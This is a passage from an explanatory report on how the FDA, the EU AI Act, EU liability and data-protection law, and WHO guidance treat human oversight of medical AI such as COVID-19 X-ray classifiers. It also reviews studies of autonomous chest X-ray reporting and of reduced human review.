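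The FDA also does not consider independent review possible when a decision is urgent, because the professional is unlikely to have time for it. Faruq and Deoras explain that automation bias increases under time pressure, and can lead a doctor to follow wrong advice or to do nothing because no alert appeared. A program that used blood tests to decide within minutes where an emergency patient should go could therefore be a medical device even if it analyzed no images.

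The 2026 version is more permissive in one respect. The FDA does not intend to enforce device rules when software gives a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. This changes little for chest-scan classifiers. Bill Lotter, a researcher at the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute, told Carey in *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance* that he expects little effect on traditional radiology AI. Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026) reports that on 7 January the FDA withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software. Innolitics' transcript of the 2026 version, as reissued three weeks later, still refers readers to the withdrawn document.

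These conditions determine only which programs fall outside regulation. They don't require a human to check every AI result. For software that is a medical device, the FDA defines the reader's role in the intended use it authorises for each product, and it can authorise a product that needs no reader. In 2018 it did so for IDx-DR, which checks retinal photographs for diabetic eye disease and gives primary-care staff a result without a specialist looking at the images.

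### The European Union's rule on human oversight

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, a binding regulation from 2024, sets rules for human oversight of high-risk AI systems. These include AI medical devices that need an independent body's assessment before sale. Software that informs a diagnosis normally needs this assessment, so a COVID-19 scan classifier would be high-risk. The developer must design the system so that the people overseeing it can do the things in the left-hand column below. The right-hand column applies each of them to a COVID-19 score from an X-ray.

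| Under Article 14, the overseer can | For a COVID-19 X-ray score, this could mean |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice faults | Knowing the local PPV, and comparing flags with later swabs by ward and machine |
| Stay aware of automation bias | Recording a reading of the X-ray before seeing the score |
| Interpret the output correctly | Knowing whether 0.8 really means an 80% chance of infection |
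| Disregard, override or reverse the output | Swabbing a patient whom the software cleared |
| Stop the system safely | Switching off the scores when performance drops |

Under Article 26 of the EU AI Act, a hospital must also assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A junior doctor who needs permission to order a swab would lack the necessary authority, even if the software explained its results well.

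Article 14 requires oversight that suits the risk, the context and the system's autonomy, but it does not require a person to approve each result before anyone acts on it. For some devices, a developer could argue that reviewing a sample of results is enough. A detector would need much closer checking if 90% of its flags were false.

Medical devices do not yet have to comply with the EU AI Act's requirements for AI in regulated products. The original date was 2 August 2027, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which lawmakers adopted on 8 July 2026 to simplify the Act, changed it. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) and the European Commission's *Timeline implementation EU AI Act* both give the new date as 2 August 2028. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, from the law firm COBALT, explains that the technical standards, assessment systems and official guidelines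 were not ready.

Even after that date, many existing products may not have to comply. Under the AI Act's grace provision, high-risk systems already on the market become subject to the rules only if their design later changes significantly. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* notes that the 2026 amendment clarified the provision's scope. In 2029, a hospital could still be using a detector whose developer never had to meet Article 14.

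What the duty requires may also change. FPF's timeline includes further legislation that the Commission must adopt to specify how the AI Act applies to regulated products. Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026) describes a separate Commission proposal from December 2025 that would make medical device law the main framework for such products. Device law already requires manufacturers to manage risks and provide clinical evidence, but it has no equivalent to the AI Act's article on human oversight.

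### WHO's advice on AI for health

WHO's *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health* (2021) gives governments, developers and health services general advice on AI. The first of its six principles, protecting autonomy, means that people should remain in control of health systems and medical decisions.

WHO also proposes a "human warranty", in which professionals, patients and designers together choose points for human supervision before and after an algorithm produces its result. For a COVID-19 detector, they might decide that a doctor must see every flag before a patient goes to a shared bay, and that a laboratory must test swabs from some cleared patients each month. This is broader than Article 14, which focuses on what a person overseeing a system in use can do.

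WHO's *Regulatory considerations on artificial intelligence for health* (2023) recommends external validation on independent data that represents the intended patients, with stricter requirements for riskier tools. The riskiest may need a randomised trial, and others may need a prospective test in real use. Almost none of the early COVID-19 classifiers would have met either standard.

### Why they want a person involved

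Regulators and WHO give several reasons for human oversight, and the evidence supports some better than others.

The best-supported reason for human review is that the software's accuracy is uncertain in a new setting. Caliman-Sturdza identifies differences between datasets and poor applicability in practice as central problems for COVID-19 diagnosis, and the armband's false alarms differed between a hospital and a school. This uncertainty supports testing the software locally at least as much as it supports checking each case. A radiologist cannot tell from one X-ray that the classifier is responding to the scanner, but an audit against several hundred swab results might show it. The FDA's follow-up study for the armband addressed the uncertainty more directly than a reviewer beside each user would have.

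The second reason is accountability. If a person makes the final decision, a harmed patient knows whom to question, and WHO asks for ways to challenge such decisions and obtain redress. In most legal systems, a doctor who relies on software still owes the patient reasonable care, and so may be liable for following a wrong score or overruling a correct one.

This can be unfair to the reviewer. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for the failure of an automated system they had little control over. A radiologist with 30 seconds per X-ray and no information about the classifier's local accuracy is in that position. Fear of blame can also distort the review, as two radiologists admitted in the aneurysm experiment.

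The EU's new Product Liability Directive moves some of the liability to manufacturers. It treats software, including AI, as a product, so a person harmed by a defect can claim compensation without proving negligence. It covers products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. If technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume that the product was defective. A low PPV is not necessarily a defect, though, particularly if the manufacturer stated it clearly and told hospitals to confirm each flag with a swab.

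The American Medical Association's policy is that developers of autonomous AI should accept liability for its misdiagnoses and carry insurance for them. The policy isn't law, but it describes a form of accountability that doesn't require a doctor to approve every result. A company can also be accountable if it has agreed to pay for its software's errors and the patient can find out that the software made the decision.

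The third reason, the patient's right to an explanation, has a limited legal basis. Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to a clear explanation of the part AI played in certain decisions about them. It covers a list of uses that includes triage of emergency patients, but not every AI medical device. It may therefore cover an X-ray classifier that determines the order in which an emergency department sees patients, but may not cover one that only informs a diagnosis.

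EU data protection law can fill part of this gap. It restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and significantly affect a person. Where it permits them, the person can usually demand human intervention and contest the result. Isolating a patient because of a score alone might count as such a decision. Having someone sign off each score may not be enough for a hospital to avoid these rules. In the 2023 SCHUFA case, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score was itself an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it. The case concerned loans, but a doctor who approves almost every flag without looking could face the same argument.

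A reviewing doctor can give a patient only a limited explanation of the software's result, since neither can tell from a heat map whether the score is right. The doctor can still say that the software flagged possible COVID-19, how often its flags are wrong at that hospital, and what the swab found.

### Where hospitals may drop the review

Regulators have begun to allow less review for some tasks, and the closest example to COVID-19 detection is the reporting of normal chest X-rays. In 2022 the Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained European certification for ChestLink, software that issues a final report without a radiologist when it classifies an X-ray as normal with high confidence. All other X-rays go to a radiologist.

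In *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI*, Plesner and colleagues (2023) ran ChestLink on stored X-rays of 1,529 patients from four Danish hospitals. The X-rays dated from January 2020, before Denmark's first confirmed COVID-19 case. Thoracic radiologists, whose readings were the reference standard, found 1,100 abnormal. ChestLink recognised 1,090 of these (99.1%), including 616 of the 617 with critical findings. The hospitals' original radiology reports had a sensitivity of 72.3% by the same standard.

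The software achieved this by being very cautious. It cleared just 120 of the 429 normal X-rays, so a hospital could have correctly automated about 8% of its reports. It also cleared 10 abnormal X-rays, which would have made about 1 in 13 of its "normal" reports wrong. That share would be smaller in a clinic with healthier patients, since 72% of the study's patients had an abnormal X-ray.

A later study by the same group, *Using AI to Identify Unremarkable Chest Radiographs for Automatic Reporting* (2024), shows how quickly the balance shifts with the threshold. The team adapted another commercial product and tested it on 1,961 patients, 730 of whom had X-rays showing nothing that needed attention.

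| Sensitivity for the other 1,231 X-rays | Unremarkable X-rays cleared | Remarkable X-rays missed |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 179 | About 1 |
| 99.0% | 344 | About 12 |
| 98.0% | 385 | About 25 |

Lowering the software's sensitivity from 99.9% to 99.0% clears 165 more unremarkable X-rays but adds about 11 misses, or 15 more cleared for each additional miss. The next reduction clears only about 3 more for each additional miss. The team also found that the software's mistakes were on average more serious for the patient than those in the radiologists' reports, so a hospital cannot compare the two by counting errors alone.

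Both studies used stored images, so they measured how often the software was right but not outcomes for patients whose X-rays no radiologist saw. They support removing review from a narrow group of results in which errors are rare, but not automating reports of suspected disease, since ChestLink still sends every X-ray it classifies as abnormal to a person. Even a correct "normal" report would not rule out COVID-19.

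Other fields are reducing human review. In a Swedish randomised trial of about 106,000 women, Gommers and colleagues (January 2026) tested AI-supported mammography, in which most scans had one reader instead of two. AI-supported screening detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% under standard double reading. According to Becker's Hospital Review, a Utah pilot that began in October 2026 lets an AI prescribe acne treatments from a short list. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the AI's decisions after they are made for patients 101 to 500, and then checks a weekly sample.

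A hospital could apply Utah's staged approach to a COVID-19 detector, but it would need many more patients. Suppose the hospital required 95% confidence that sensitivity was at least 99% before it stopped checking the patients the software cleared. It would have to swab every patient until it had found about 300 infected ones, and the software would have to flag all of them. At 4.8% prevalence, that means testing about 6,250 patients. Even at its setting with 85% sensitivity, the Dutch X-ray system would miss about 45 of the 300 on average.
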